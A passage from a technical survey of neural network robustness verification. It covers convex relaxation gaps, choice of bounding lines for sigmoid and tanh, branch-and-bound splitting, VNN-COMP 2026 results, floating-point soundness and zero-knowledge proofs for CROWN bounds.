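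They also measured the barrier on ReLU networks, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. One MNIST network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained normally. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03, attacks fooled the network on 20.4 percent of test images. An exact solver, limited to one hour, put the true figure between 20.4 and 48.7 percent. The best relaxation could guarantee only that it was at most 65.7 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for a fast method with one line per side. The size of the gap depends heavily on training. For a network trained to suit this kind of relaxation, with a permitted change of 0.1, the true figure was 14.5 percent and the best relaxation guaranteed at most 17.2 percent.

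### Functions that no ReLU network makes easy

If training can shrink the gap, a suitable network might remove it. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) studies which piecewise linear functions can be written as a ReLU network for which a given relaxation is precise. A relaxation is precise if the bounds it computes equal the function's true minimum and maximum on every box.

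For functions of one variable, the answers are mostly positive:

| Relaxation | All monotone functions | All convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with α fixed at 0 or at 1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle relaxation | yes | yes | open |
| All neurons of a layer together | yes | yes | yes |

The triangle relaxation is also precise for many more networks than DeepPoly is. A network can build a convex function from a linear term plus one ReLU for each kink, and each ReLU can face left or right. The triangle relaxation is precise for every combination of directions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of kinks. DeepPoly with α = 0 is precise for exactly one network of a similar form for each convex function.

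Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two variables, max(x, y), has a precise triangle analysis. Any such network has a point on the line x = y around which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. Near that point, one can merge all the ReLUs into a single one without loosening the analysis, which leaves y + ReLU(x − y). The triangle relaxation gives that network an upper bound of 3/2 on the unit square instead of 1, as in the example from Hjort and Rezine. The maximum is convex and increasing in both variables, so not all functions with these properties have a network with a precise triangle analysis. The result also holds for every weaker relaxation, including DeepPoly and interval propagation.

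The failure is surprising because the maximum of an increasing function on a box is easy to find, since it is always at the upper corner. But the theorem doesn't imply a large gap. Wang, Albarghouthi and Jha's result from an earlier section guarantees that there are networks whose interval bounds are arbitrarily close to the true range, though not necessarily exact.

The theorem also assumes that the relaxation uses only a neuron's pre-activation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier by considering all the inputs of a neuron together. On the unit square, ReLU(x − y) is never larger than 1 − y, so

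y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ y + 1 − y = 1,

which is exact. The secant can't provide this inequality, because it depends on x and y only through their difference.

Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, extend such relaxations to activations with any number of linear pieces. They note that even one ReLU can need 2^n inequalities, where n is the number of its non-zero weights, so they start with a few and add others only when the current solution violates them. For staircase functions, whose pieces all have slope zero or one common slope, their algorithm finds a violated inequality in time proportional to n log n plus the larger of n and the number of pieces.

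### When splitting settles every property

For ReLU networks, neuron splitting is complete, because splitting all n neurons at zero leaves at most 2^n linear cases. Anderson and colleagues prove this for one layer, where 2^n linear programs give the exact answer. In each case, the verifier must minimise over only the inputs that satisfy the sign conditions, using either a linear program or optimal multipliers. Minimising over the whole box instead may give a bound that is too low.

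Input splitting along the axes lacks this guarantee, even for ReLU. With the bounds above, it never proves max(x, y) ≤ 1, although it proves max(x, y) ≤ 1.01 once s is below 0.02. Hjort and Rezine's method uses cuts to prove max(x, y) ≤ 1, but they don't guarantee that it terminates on every network.

Sigmoid and tanh stay curved on every piece, so splitting can't make the lines exact. Henriksen and Lomuscio therefore describe VeriNet as complete for ReLU networks but only sound for sigmoid and tanh networks. Repeatedly halving the whole input box still decides every property whose minimum margin is not zero. If the minimum is positive, the error A·M·C²·w² eventually falls below it. If the minimum is negative, the margin is negative throughout a small region around the worst input, and a verifier that also tests the centre of each box eventually tests a point in that region.

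Neuron splitting converges for the same reason if the verifier keeps narrowing every interval that matters and uses the split conditions. If the splitting rule never selects some neuron with loose bounds, it can leave a gap that more splitting never closes. This happens in the running example when only the first neuron is split.

As with the bounding networks, the method may run forever if the minimum is exactly zero, as it is for the property y ≥ 0 in the running example. The midpoint tangents never prove this property because their lower bound rises towards zero without reaching it. The best lines prove it with two boxes because the tangent at zero is exact there. To guarantee an answer, the user can choose a tolerance δ and accept either a proof that the margin never falls below −δ or an input at which the margin is at most zero. With smooth activations, boxes with sides proportional to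 √δ are small enough to give one of these answers, so the number of boxes can grow like δ^(−d/2) for a network with d inputs.

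## Experiments on the choice of line and on finer partitions

Refinement eventually closes the gap with any of the lines described so far, but a verifier has a time limit and usually stops long before that. Experiments can show how much the choice of line and splitting each help within that limit. Most count the properties a tool proves or measure the certified radius, the largest ε the tool can certify around an input. Hardly any measure the gap between a bound and the true output, so they rarely allow a direct test of the h² rate.

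### Choosing lines by area

Henriksen and Lomuscio designed VeriNet to use the line that leaves the least area between it and the curve. For the upper line on an S-shaped function, VeriNet uses the secant if it is sound, and otherwise the tangent at the midpoint if that is sound. If neither is sound, it uses the line that starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve further along, at the point d. Programs that construct lines automatically for newer activation functions, such as Swish, are often designed to minimize this area too.

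VeriNet finds d by an iteration that starts at the right endpoint. Each step draws the secant from l to the current point, then moves to the point on the concave part where the curve has that secant's slope. Every point visited lies to the right of d and gives a sound upper line, so the iteration can safely be stopped at any step. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the iteration goes from 2 to 1.068, 0.920 and 0.917.

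On a sigmoid and a tanh network with 3,000 hidden neurons each, VeriNet proved more images robust than DeepPoly. Henriksen and Lomuscio think the least-area lines are the most likely reason. Their test can't confirm this because the tools also differ in other ways. VeriNet carries bounds through the network differently, uses a linear programming solver and can split neurons, while DeepPoly guards against rounding errors.

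Shi and colleagues later ran VeriNet on six smaller MNIST networks and compared the results with those published for DeepPoly. Out of 100 images per network, VeriNet verified 65, 81 and 56 on the three sigmoid networks, and DeepPoly verified 30, 43 and 38. On the three tanh networks, VeriNet verified 31, 30 and 16, fewer than DeepPoly's 38, 39 and 18, even though only VeriNet can split neurons.

### Why less area can give a worse bound

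Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, give an example in which the lines with less area prove less. (They are a different team from the one that introduced CROWN.) Their example is equivalent to finding a lower bound on

F = 7σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁ − x₂), for x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2]. The true minimum of F is at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where F = 7 · 0.119 − 0.5 = 0.334, so F is positive throughout the box.

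| Lines on the two neurons | Area between the lines on each neuron | Lower bound on F |
|---|---|---|
| Least area on both | 0.22 | −0.075 |
| Endpoint tangents on both | 1.37 | 0.164 |
| Endpoint tangents on the first, least area on the second | 1.37 and 0.22 | 0.307 |

The lines with the least area fail to prove that F is positive, while lines with six times the area succeed. (The paper prints the first two bounds as −0.079 and 0.177, which differ slightly from the exact values.)

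At the worst input, the first neuron's pre-activation is −2, the left end of its interval. The least-area lower line is 0.055 below the sigmoid there. Multiplied by the output weight of 7, this gives an error of 0.38, which is more than the margin. The tangent at −2 is exact there. The second neuron's pre-activation is 0, the middle of its interval, where the least-area upper line is 0.027 too high and the tangent at the right endpoint is 0.171 too high. The best bound therefore needs a different kind of line on each neuron. No choice of single lines can improve on 0.307, because at the worst input the first line is exact and the second coincides with the concave envelope.

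The area weights the gap equally at every value of z, but the output bound depends on the gaps at one input, each multiplied by its neuron's coefficient. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish neuron-wise tightness, a comparison of lines on a single activation function, from network-wise tightness, a comparison of the output bounds that the lines produce.

### Certified radii for four rules

To compare rules fairly, Zhang and colleagues reimplemented them in the same Python code. They first tested the rules from the tools VeriNet, DeepCert and RobustVerifier on 20 sigmoid networks, with 100 images per network. DeepCert uses the tangent parallel to the secant where VeriNet uses the midpoint tangent. RobustVerifier derives its lines from a Taylor expansion at the midpoint.

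VeriNet's rule gave the largest mean radius on 13 networks and DeepCert's on the other 7, but their mean radii differed by less than 3 percent on every network. A small difference is expected because the two rules choose nearly the same lines. They agree on intervals where the upper and lower lines each pass through an endpoint and touch the curve elsewhere. On intervals without an inflection point, they usually choose tangents at nearby points. For tanh on [0, 2], DeepCert's tangent point is about 0.91 and VeriNet's is 1.

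Zhang and colleagues then added their own rule, NeWise. It requires the upper line to meet the curve at the right endpoint and the lower line to meet it at the left endpoint, and minimises the area subject to that. On convex or concave intervals, it gives the same secants and endpoint tangents as DeepPoly. On intervals that cross the inflection point, NeWise is often tighter than DeepPoly because it sets each line's slope separately.

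| Network | Mean radius with NeWise | DeepCert | VeriNet's rule | RobustVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 8 layers | 0.1191 | 0.0878 | 0.0882 | 0.0685 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3 layers of 2 filters | 0.0607 | 0.0579 | 0.0580 | 0.0569 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 6 × 500 | 0.0685 | 0.0778 | 0.0776 | 0.0665 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 3 × 50 | 0.0041 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0042 |
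| Fashion-MNIST, 4 × 100, non-negative weights | 0.0312 | 0.0188 | 0.0194 | 0.0159 |

On networks with weights of both signs, NeWise gave a larger mean radius than VeriNet's rule for all 11 convolutional networks, by 35 percent on the eight-layer network and by less than 7 percent on the others. It gave a smaller mean radius for all 9 fully connected networks, by between 6 and 13 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are more likely to be monotone because they reuse the same weights across an image, but they didn't test this explanation.

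They tracked how the pre-activation intervals changed from layer to layer in two networks with five hidden layers. VeriNet's rule certified the larger radius on one network and DeepCert's on the other. In each case, the rule that certified the larger radius also tended to produce narrower intervals in the later layers. This is consistent with back-substitution, where a narrow interval allows tighter lines in every layer that follows.

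### What the optimality theorem covers

Zhang and colleagues prove that NeWise's lines give the best possible bounds on each output of certain monotone networks. Each input must push all first-layer neurons in the same direction, and all later weights must be non-negative. Every neuron then reaches its lower limit at the same corner of the input box, where NeWise's lower lines are exact. For the same reason, interval propagation also gives exact output ranges for these networks, so a verifier that compares the separate ranges of two outputs does no better with NeWise's lines than with interval propagation.

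To prove robustness, it is better to bound the margin as one expression, but subtracting one output from another introduces a negative weight, which the theorem doesn't cover. The earlier example y = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) is the margin between two outputs of a network that meets all the theorem's conditions. For this example, NeWise would use the same lines as DeepPoly, which gave much looser bounds on y than the midpoint tangents did.

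NeWise gave the largest mean radius on all 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights, exceeding DeepCert's by 2 to 66 percent. These networks are less useful in practice because the constraint on their weights restricts what they can learn. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only around 40 percent.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger improvement, 251 percent, but this figure compares standard deviations of the radii across images, not means. It comes from a tanh network with non-negative weights, where the standard deviation rose from 0.0008 to 0.0027. Zhang and colleagues treat a larger standard deviation as a sign that a method responds better to differences between images, but it doesn't by itself mean tighter bounds. On the eight-layer convolutional network, the standard deviation was 122 percent higher than RobustVerifier's, and the mean was 74 percent higher.

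### Fitting the lines to the output

A verifier can optimise the lines for the output being bounded instead of choosing them by a fixed rule. Shi and colleagues report results for four sigmoid and four tanh networks on MNIST, with 100 images per network. The table gives the total counts. PRIMA is a verifier that bounds groups of neurons together. The last row is the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample.

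| Method | Sigmoid, out of 400 | Tanh, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 141 | 111 |
| CROWN | 230 | 141 |
| PRIMA | 233 | 211 |
| Optimised lines | 289 | 264 |
| Optimised lines and neuron splitting | 308 | 277 |
| No counterexample found | 381 | 385 |

Earlier work found that DeepPoly and CROWN are equivalent on ReLU networks, so most of the difference between them here probably comes from the lines they choose. CROWN verified more images in total, but DeepPoly verified more on two of the tanh networks, by 38 to 18 and 39 to 24. Optimising the lines added 182 images to CROWN's total, and splitting neurons added only 32 more. Shi and colleagues suggest that splitting had little effect on some of these networks because they were not trained for robustness, which left the initial bounds very loose.

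Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, optimise the slope of each sigmoid line directly. A tangent of slope m touches the concave part of the sigmoid at

z = arcosh(1/(2m) − 1),

and the lower line touches the convex part at minus this value. For m = 0.204 the formula gives 0.917, the tangent point from the example on [−2, 2]. The slope therefore determines the whole line, and their method, α-sig, can improve all the slopes together by gradient steps. (The printed test for when to use the secant compares inputs where it should compare values of the sigmoid, and no interval of positive width can satisfy it.)

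One experiment compared α-sig with α-CROWN on random sigmoid networks with four hidden layers, using 300 gradient steps for each method. There were five networks of each size, with all weights drawn from the same distribution. With 50 or more neurons per layer, α-sig's lower bounds were better on every network, but only by 0.1 to 1.3 percent. With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, they ranged from 33 percent worse to 28 percent better. Each percentage is the difference between the two bounds divided by the size of α-CROWN's bound. Adding a constant to the network's output would change these percentages, so they don't show how much of the gap between α-CROWN's bound and the true minimum α-sig closed.

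The two methods in this comparison also differ in more than their choice of lines. Chevalier and colleagues used interval propagation to find α-sig's pre-activation intervals, while α-CROWN computed narrower ones. In a second test with progressively smaller weights, α-CROWN did better by up to 32 percent on the smallest networks, which Chevalier and colleagues attribute to its narrower intervals. Skipping the extra interval computation also made α-sig faster. It took 0.1 seconds with 5 neurons per layer, compared with 37 for α-CROWN, and 10 seconds with 1,000 neurons per layer, compared with 83. Part of this difference may come from the software, since Chevalier and colleagues wrote α-sig separately in Julia.

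### Planes for recurrent networks

Recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech, often multiply two activations. In the LSTM, a common type, one such product is σ(x) · tanh(y). It has two inputs, so a verifier must enclose it between planes instead of lines. The volume between two planes over a rectangle is the rectangle's area times the vertical distance between the planes at its centre. Choosing the planes that minimise this volume extends the least-area rule to two inputs.

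Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, found it better to combine the volume with a second quantity. They added up how far each plane's height at the four corners differs from its height at the centre, which favours flatter planes. They tried weights in steps of 0.001 and kept those that gave the highest average certified margin. These were 0.674 for the height at the centre, which determines the volume, and 0.326 for flatness.

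Their method can also divide the rectangle into up to 16 parts and compute lower and upper planes for each part. It then takes one weighted average of the lower planes and another of the upper planes. It uses gradient descent to find the weights that give the best margin. Lin and colleagues report higher verification accuracy than earlier methods on four data sets of images, speech and text.

This widens the search for one good plane but does not refine the bounds in the sense of the convergence theorems. An average of planes is still a single plane, so finer divisions can't bring it closer to the surface than the convex hull allows. The average is also guaranteed to be sound on the whole rectangle only if every plane in it is, and a plane that is sound on one part may cross the surface elsewhere.

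### Verified counts with and without splitting

GenBaB refines the bounds by splitting pre-activation intervals and giving each case new lines. Shi and colleagues tested it on networks they had trained on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks, with pixel changes of up to 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. They kept 100 images per network after removing those that CROWN could already verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. The table shows their total results for each activation function. "Basic splitting" uses the older BaBSR rule to choose the neuron and always splits at the midpoint. The second-to-last column uses GenBaB's rule for choosing the neuron instead, and the last column also uses its table of split points.

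| Activation | Images | No splitting | Basic splitting | Better choice of neuron | Better split points too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 400 | 126 | 138 | 193 | 196 |
| Tanh | 200 | 31 | 42 | 58 | 59 |
| Sine | 300 | 10 | 24 | 111 | 117 |
| GELU | 300 | 104 | 157 | 169 | 186 |

Splitting helped most with sine, where the share of verified images rose from 3 to 39 percent. For sigmoid, tanh and sine, most of the gain came from choosing the right neuron to split, and the split points made little difference. For GELU, basic splitting gave most of the gain, and better split points added more verified images than the better choice of neuron. These percentages apply only to the images left after filtering, so splitting would raise the share by less on an ordinary test set.

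Splitting helped less as the networks got wider. For sine networks with four layers, it added 56 verified images at 100 neurons per layer, 33 at 200 and 18 at 500. For GELU, the gains were 38, 32 and 12. A wider network has more neurons that may need splitting, and each new bound takes longer to compute. The number of verified images kept rising with running time, so the counts at 300 seconds don't show what splitting could achieve with more time.

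Shi and colleagues needed only 49 to 112 seconds to build the table of split points for each of these four activation functions, and about 12 minutes for a network with products. They build the table once per network and reuse it for every image.

Splitting increased the number of verified images on four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, from 1, 3, 11 and 7 to 49, 72, 65 and 56. These networks contain ReLUs as well as products, quotients and exponentials. When Shi and colleagues split only the ReLUs, the counts were 47, 70, 63 and 55. ReLU splits therefore account for nearly all of the gain, and also splitting the curved functions adds one or two images per network. On three LSTMs, which have no ReLUs, splitting raised the counts from 82, 16 and 9 to 84, 20 and 14.

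The number of verified images measures the practical value of splitting, but not how fast the gap shrinks. A small improvement is enough to verify many images if their lower bounds are just below zero, while even a fourfold reduction in the gap may verify none if the bounds are far below zero.

### Five and ten segments on a tanh network

A test of the h² rate has to keep the network and the input box fixed and vary only the partition. Kofnov and colleagues come closest to this with their iris network, which has three layers of 12 tanh neurons. They plotted its bounds with 5 segments per convex or concave part of tanh, and again with 10.

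If a neuron's partition has segments of equal width h, going from 5 to 10 segments halves h and reduces the proved upper bound on the gap to a quarter. The plots are consistent with this, but they aren't enough to test it because the paper gives no numerical gaps for this network. Two exact gaps would still give only one ratio, which isn't enough to tell whether the rate has stabilized. A proper test would measure the largest gap at four or more levels of refinement.

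The ratio of the errors before and after the first halving can be misleading. For y = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) with midpoint tangents, the first halving of the input box removes less than a quarter of the error in CROWN's upper bound, but the next two each remove more than three quarters of the remaining error.

### Measured gaps in the cdf

Kofnov and colleagues measured the gap between their upper and lower bounds on the output's cdf in 262 tests of small networks on the Diabetes, Iris and Wine data sets. For Diabetes, they added normally distributed noise to one input of each test case. For Iris and Wine, they followed an earlier experiment that deleted 25 or 50 percent of the test data and filled in the missing values 50 times by a statistical method. This gave each missing input a distribution that was a mixture of normal curves. The table shows the mean gap, with the number of tests in brackets.

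| Data set | 1 random input | 2 random inputs | 3 random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0134 (73) | | |
| Iris, 25% deleted | 0.0099 (25) | 0.0124 (10) | |
| Iris, 50% deleted | 0.0553 (20) | 0.0471 (23) | 0.0686 (8) |
| Wine, 25% deleted | 0.0201 (32) | 0.0091 (8) | 0.00008 (2) |
| Wine, 50% deleted | 0.0759 (27) | 0.0421 (21) | 0.0661 (13) |

The mean gaps range from 0.00008 to 0.076, but the smallest comes from only two tests. The average gap over all tests on a data set was about four or five times as large when half of the data was deleted as when a quarter was. In most rows the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a few tests with wide gaps probably account for much of the average.

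These results don't test secants and tangents, because none of the networks has curved activation functions. The Diabetes network uses ReLU. The Iris and Wine networks come from the developers of Piecewise Linear Transformation (PLT), which estimates output distributions but handles only piecewise linear activations. The construction leaves linear pieces unchanged, so each bounding network is identical to the original. The whole gap comes from the other approximation, which replaces the input's density with constants on small simplices.

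The table can't confirm uniform convergence of the density bounds either. Pólya's theorem concerns the largest gap over all values of y, while the table gives averages and shows only one level of refinement for each test. To measure convergence, one would have to repeat a test with smaller and smaller simplices and record the largest gap each time.

Kofnov and colleagues also compared their bounds with a Monte Carlo estimate of the cdf from 100 million random samples, which has a standard error of at most 0.00005 at any point. Yet for Iris with 25 percent deleted and one random input, the estimate fell outside the bounds at an average of 1,093 out of 8,000 grid points. PLT's estimate fell outside them at 1,604 points.

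An estimate outside correctly computed bounds must be wrong. Because the sampling error is so small, at least one of the two bounds must be extremely close to the true cdf at most of the points where an estimate falls outside them. Kofnov and colleagues say that this happens mainly where the cdf is nearly flat. The mean gap in these tests is 0.0099, about 200 times the largest possible standard error, so the bounds must be much further apart elsewhere. The number of estimates outside the bounds shows that the bounds are tight in places, but it doesn't measure the largest gap.

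### The cost of more segments

With 5 segments per convex or concave part, each bound on tanh has 16 distinct lines, so the iris network's bounding networks need up to 1,152 ReLUs. Using 10 segments almost doubles this maximum, to 2,232.

The time for an exact search may grow by much more than that, but Kofnov and colleagues report no running times or memory use for either number of segments. They leave better performance on larger networks to future work. GenBaB's experiments record running time, but they vary the number of splits, not the number of segments per neuron. None of the experiments described here measures how time and memory grow with the number of segments on a large network, so it is unclear when a verifier should partition every neuron more finely and when it should split only the few neurons that matter most.

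## Competition results and tests of verifier software

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held annually since 2020, runs many complete programs on the same problems, whereas research papers usually test a method on networks that its authors chose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July 2026, for thirteen tools.

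### How the competition works

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The entrants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking. In 2026 they chose 24, with 3,373 instances in total. Time limits are often short, such as 20 seconds per instance for a text classifier, 100 for vision transformers and 116 for ACAS Xu.

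The organisers run the tools on cloud machines that cost the same to rent. Each team chooses its machine type, for example one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or one with 32 and a GPU. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. There is no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

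For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that the organisers can run through the network. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. It also loses 150 points for an invalid or missing counterexample, so the number of penalties doesn't show how many proofs were false. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave 963 correct answers on the text benchmark, but 86 penalties cut its score there to zero.

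### Results on curved functions

α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points and decided 3,164 instances. It had also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

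The table shows how many instances each tool decided on the six main benchmarks with curved functions. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits.

| Benchmark | Curved functions | Largest network, parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn4sys | sigmoid | 37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 | 26 |
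| dist_shift | sigmoid | 855,000 | 792 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 61 |
| ml4acopf | sigmoid, sine, cosine, squares | 680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 | 17 |
| cGAN | softmax, in some networks | 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 0 |
| yolo | sigmoid | unclear | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 | 64 | 8 |
| ViT | softmax | 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 | 0 |

(The published size of the yolo network is nearly the same as the nn4sys entry and looks like a copying error.) None of the benchmark descriptions mentions tanh or GELU, so these results provide little evidence about either function.

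The number of parameters does not predict difficulty well. The leading tools decided nearly every instance on networks with tens of millions of parameters and few inputs, but struggled with vision transformers that are hundreds of times smaller and have 3,072 inputs. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, uses ReLU and max pooling. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on it, though three took more than 1,000 seconds each. Three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu instances, some of which originally took days.

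On ViT, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, at about one second each, while α,β-CROWN left 77 undecided. Because scores are relative, this reduced α,β-CROWN's ViT score from 100 to 61.5. ACT's result would be a large advance if all the proofs are sound, but that can't be confirmed from the competition results and needs a separate check. The benchmark's designers removed most images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining set may not expose unsound verifiers. On dist_shift, ACT received penalties on seven of the eight instances that other tools refuted, though the totals don't show whether it gave false proofs or invalid counterexamples.

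### What a ranking can't show

A tool can score points in the competition without being sound. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property is true if the output range it has found contains no violations. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and gave it full marks on two benchmarks, because the answers happened to be right or nobody refuted them.

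Two benchmarks test soundness directly. One encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers as networks, and the other hides counterexamples where ordinary attacks rarely find them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of the hidden counterexamples and received one penalty. No tool had a valid counterexample for the penalized instance, so the penalty must have been for an invalid counterexample rather than a false proof. Both benchmarks use only ReLU networks, so neither can expose an error in the bounding lines for sigmoid or softmax.

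The ranking also can't isolate the quality of the bounds, because the tools differ in their attacks, splitting rules, hardware and tuning. PyRAT, for example, ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026. The choice of problems also affects the ranking. The α,β-CROWN team proposed three of the six benchmarks in the table, and filtered the ViT benchmark to remove the images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify.

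SuperSimple is the best guide to what one line per side achieves without splitting, because it takes its bounds from the same software library as α,β-CROWN. It proved 53 of the 64 properties that α,β-CROWN proved on dist_shift, but only 26 of 194 on nn4sys. Splitting probably explains much of the difference on nn4sys, though SuperSimple also ran without a GPU.

### How rounding makes a line unsound

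The proofs in earlier sections assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation to a limited number of digits. A secant or tangent has no margin for error where it touches the curve, so even a tiny rounding error can put the line on the wrong side of the curve.

Suppose a computer rounds slopes to three decimals and is otherwise exact. The sigmoid is convex on [−1, 0], so its secant is an upper bound there. The secant starts at σ(−1) = 0.26894 with slope 0.23106, which the computer rounds to 0.231. The rounded line reaches only 0.49994 at z = 0, where σ(0) = 0.5. The bound is therefore unsound, because the line falls below the sigmoid on the last 0.003 of the interval. The error is at most 0.00006, which is small compared with the largest gap between the exact secant and the sigmoid, 0.0071.

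On the narrower piece [−0.40, −0.39], the secant's slope is 0.240496, which rounds to 0.240. The sigmoid is steeper than 0.240 everywhere on this piece, so the rounded line is below the curve at every point except the left endpoint. At the right endpoint, the line is 0.0000050 too low. The exact secant is never more than 0.0000006 above the curve.

On a piece of width h, a slope error of s moves the far end of the line by sh. The secant's gap is at most Mh²/8, so this rounding error is at least 8s/(Mh) times the gap, a ratio that grows as the pieces shrink. An error in the line's height is worse because it doesn't shrink with h.

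Real computers round much more finely. In single precision (32-bit), rounding changes a number between 0.5 and 1 by at most 0.00000003. The limit Mh²/8 for tanh falls to that size with about 3,600 equal pieces on [0, 2]. Reaching the corresponding rounding error in double precision (64-bit) takes about 80 million pieces. Verifiers rarely divide one activation so finely, but rounding errors also accumulate over the thousands of additions in a layer. Branch and bound adds to the risk because it accepts a case as soon as the lower bound is positive, even if the bound is only 0.000000001.

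### Outward rounding

A verifier can keep its bounds sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. DeepPoly and DeepZ, an earlier verifier from the same group, both do this. In the example on [−0.40, −0.39], the slope should round up to 0.241. The line then ends 0.0000050 above the curve instead of below it.

The safe direction to round a slope depends on the sign of the number it multiplies. For an upper line drawn from the left endpoint, the slope multiplies z − l, which is never negative, so it must be rounded up. For an upper line drawn from the right endpoint, the slope multiplies z − u, which is never positive, so it must be rounded down. During back-substitution the sign may vary over the box, so DeepPoly stores each coefficient as a narrow interval, such as [0.240, 0.241], and uses whichever end gives the safer bound. The verifier must also allow for errors in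 the computed values of functions such as tanh.

Outward rounding loosens the bounds slightly and limits their convergence. With a fixed number of digits, a finer partition can't reduce the gap below the rounding error in the line's height.

It also requires control over the direction of rounding, which common GPU libraries don't normally offer. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound under floating-point arithmetic, but in the 2026 competition report they limit this claim to calculations on a CPU.

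### Rounding in the network itself

A bound that is sound for a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that users run. In single precision, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸. If it computes 10⁸ − 10⁸ first, the result is 1. A narrow interval around the exact answer, 1, does not contain 0.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori and colleagues, 2021) used sums of this kind to hide a backdoor that an exact verifier missed. The paper proposed disrupting the cancellation by making very small changes to the weights, but warned that other numerical attacks might still work. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues more broadly that verifiers described as sound are wrong to bound the full-precision model, because the deployed network's output depends on the precision and order of its operations.

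Verifying the deployed program directly is difficult. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the usual file formats for networks omit details such as number types and numerical optimisations. Tools that analyse program code can account for these details but scale poorly to large networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates that use Lipschitz constants.

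The competition has changed its rules for similar reasons. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If its output satisfies them only to within 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof.

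Verifiers can earn points for contradictory answers. On an extended benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control instances, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and refuted the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. So at least one property has both a credited proof and a credited counterexample, probably because of the tolerance on outputs.

Some developers have added safeguards. α,β-CROWN can run in single or double precision, and ACT checks its computed bounds against sampled runs of the network to detect unsoundness. Agate received 955 penalties. Its developer attributed part of the poor result to a bug that produced invalid counterexamples, and has fixed the bug.

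### Checking CROWN's lines by zero-knowledge proof

An independent check could expose a false proof even if nobody finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues write that a long-term goal of the competition is to require proofs for verified properties. *Certified but Private* presents PANDA, a system that produces such proofs for CROWN. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it, in this case the network's weights.

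The network's owner first runs CROWN as usual, then publishes commitments that fix the weights and every intermediate value without revealing them. The owner also proves that each step of the calculation is correct, including the matrix products, the separation of positive and negative coefficients, and the rounding. The bounding lines are harder to check because each must stay on the correct side of the activation curve at infinitely many points.

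To check whether a line with slope a bounds an S-shaped function, PANDA needs to compare the two at only four points: the endpoints l and u, and the points z₁ ≤ 0 ≤ z₂ where the curve also has slope a. Kern and colleagues' shifting method compares the same four points. An upper line must be on or above the curve at l and u, and at z₁ and z₂ if they lie in the interval.

Revealing whether z₁ and z₂ lie in the interval would leak information about the weights, so PANDA uses conditions that don't depend on it. It requires the upper line to be on or above the curve at l, u and z₁, and adds the condition

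(u − z₂) · (line at z₂ − σ(z₂)) ≥ 0.

If z₂ is less than u, this forces the line to be on or above the curve at z₂. If z₂ is greater than u, the endpoint checks already guarantee soundness, and CROWN's lines satisfy the extra condition anyway. The owner must also prove that the curve has slope a at both points. Lower lines have mirror-image conditions.

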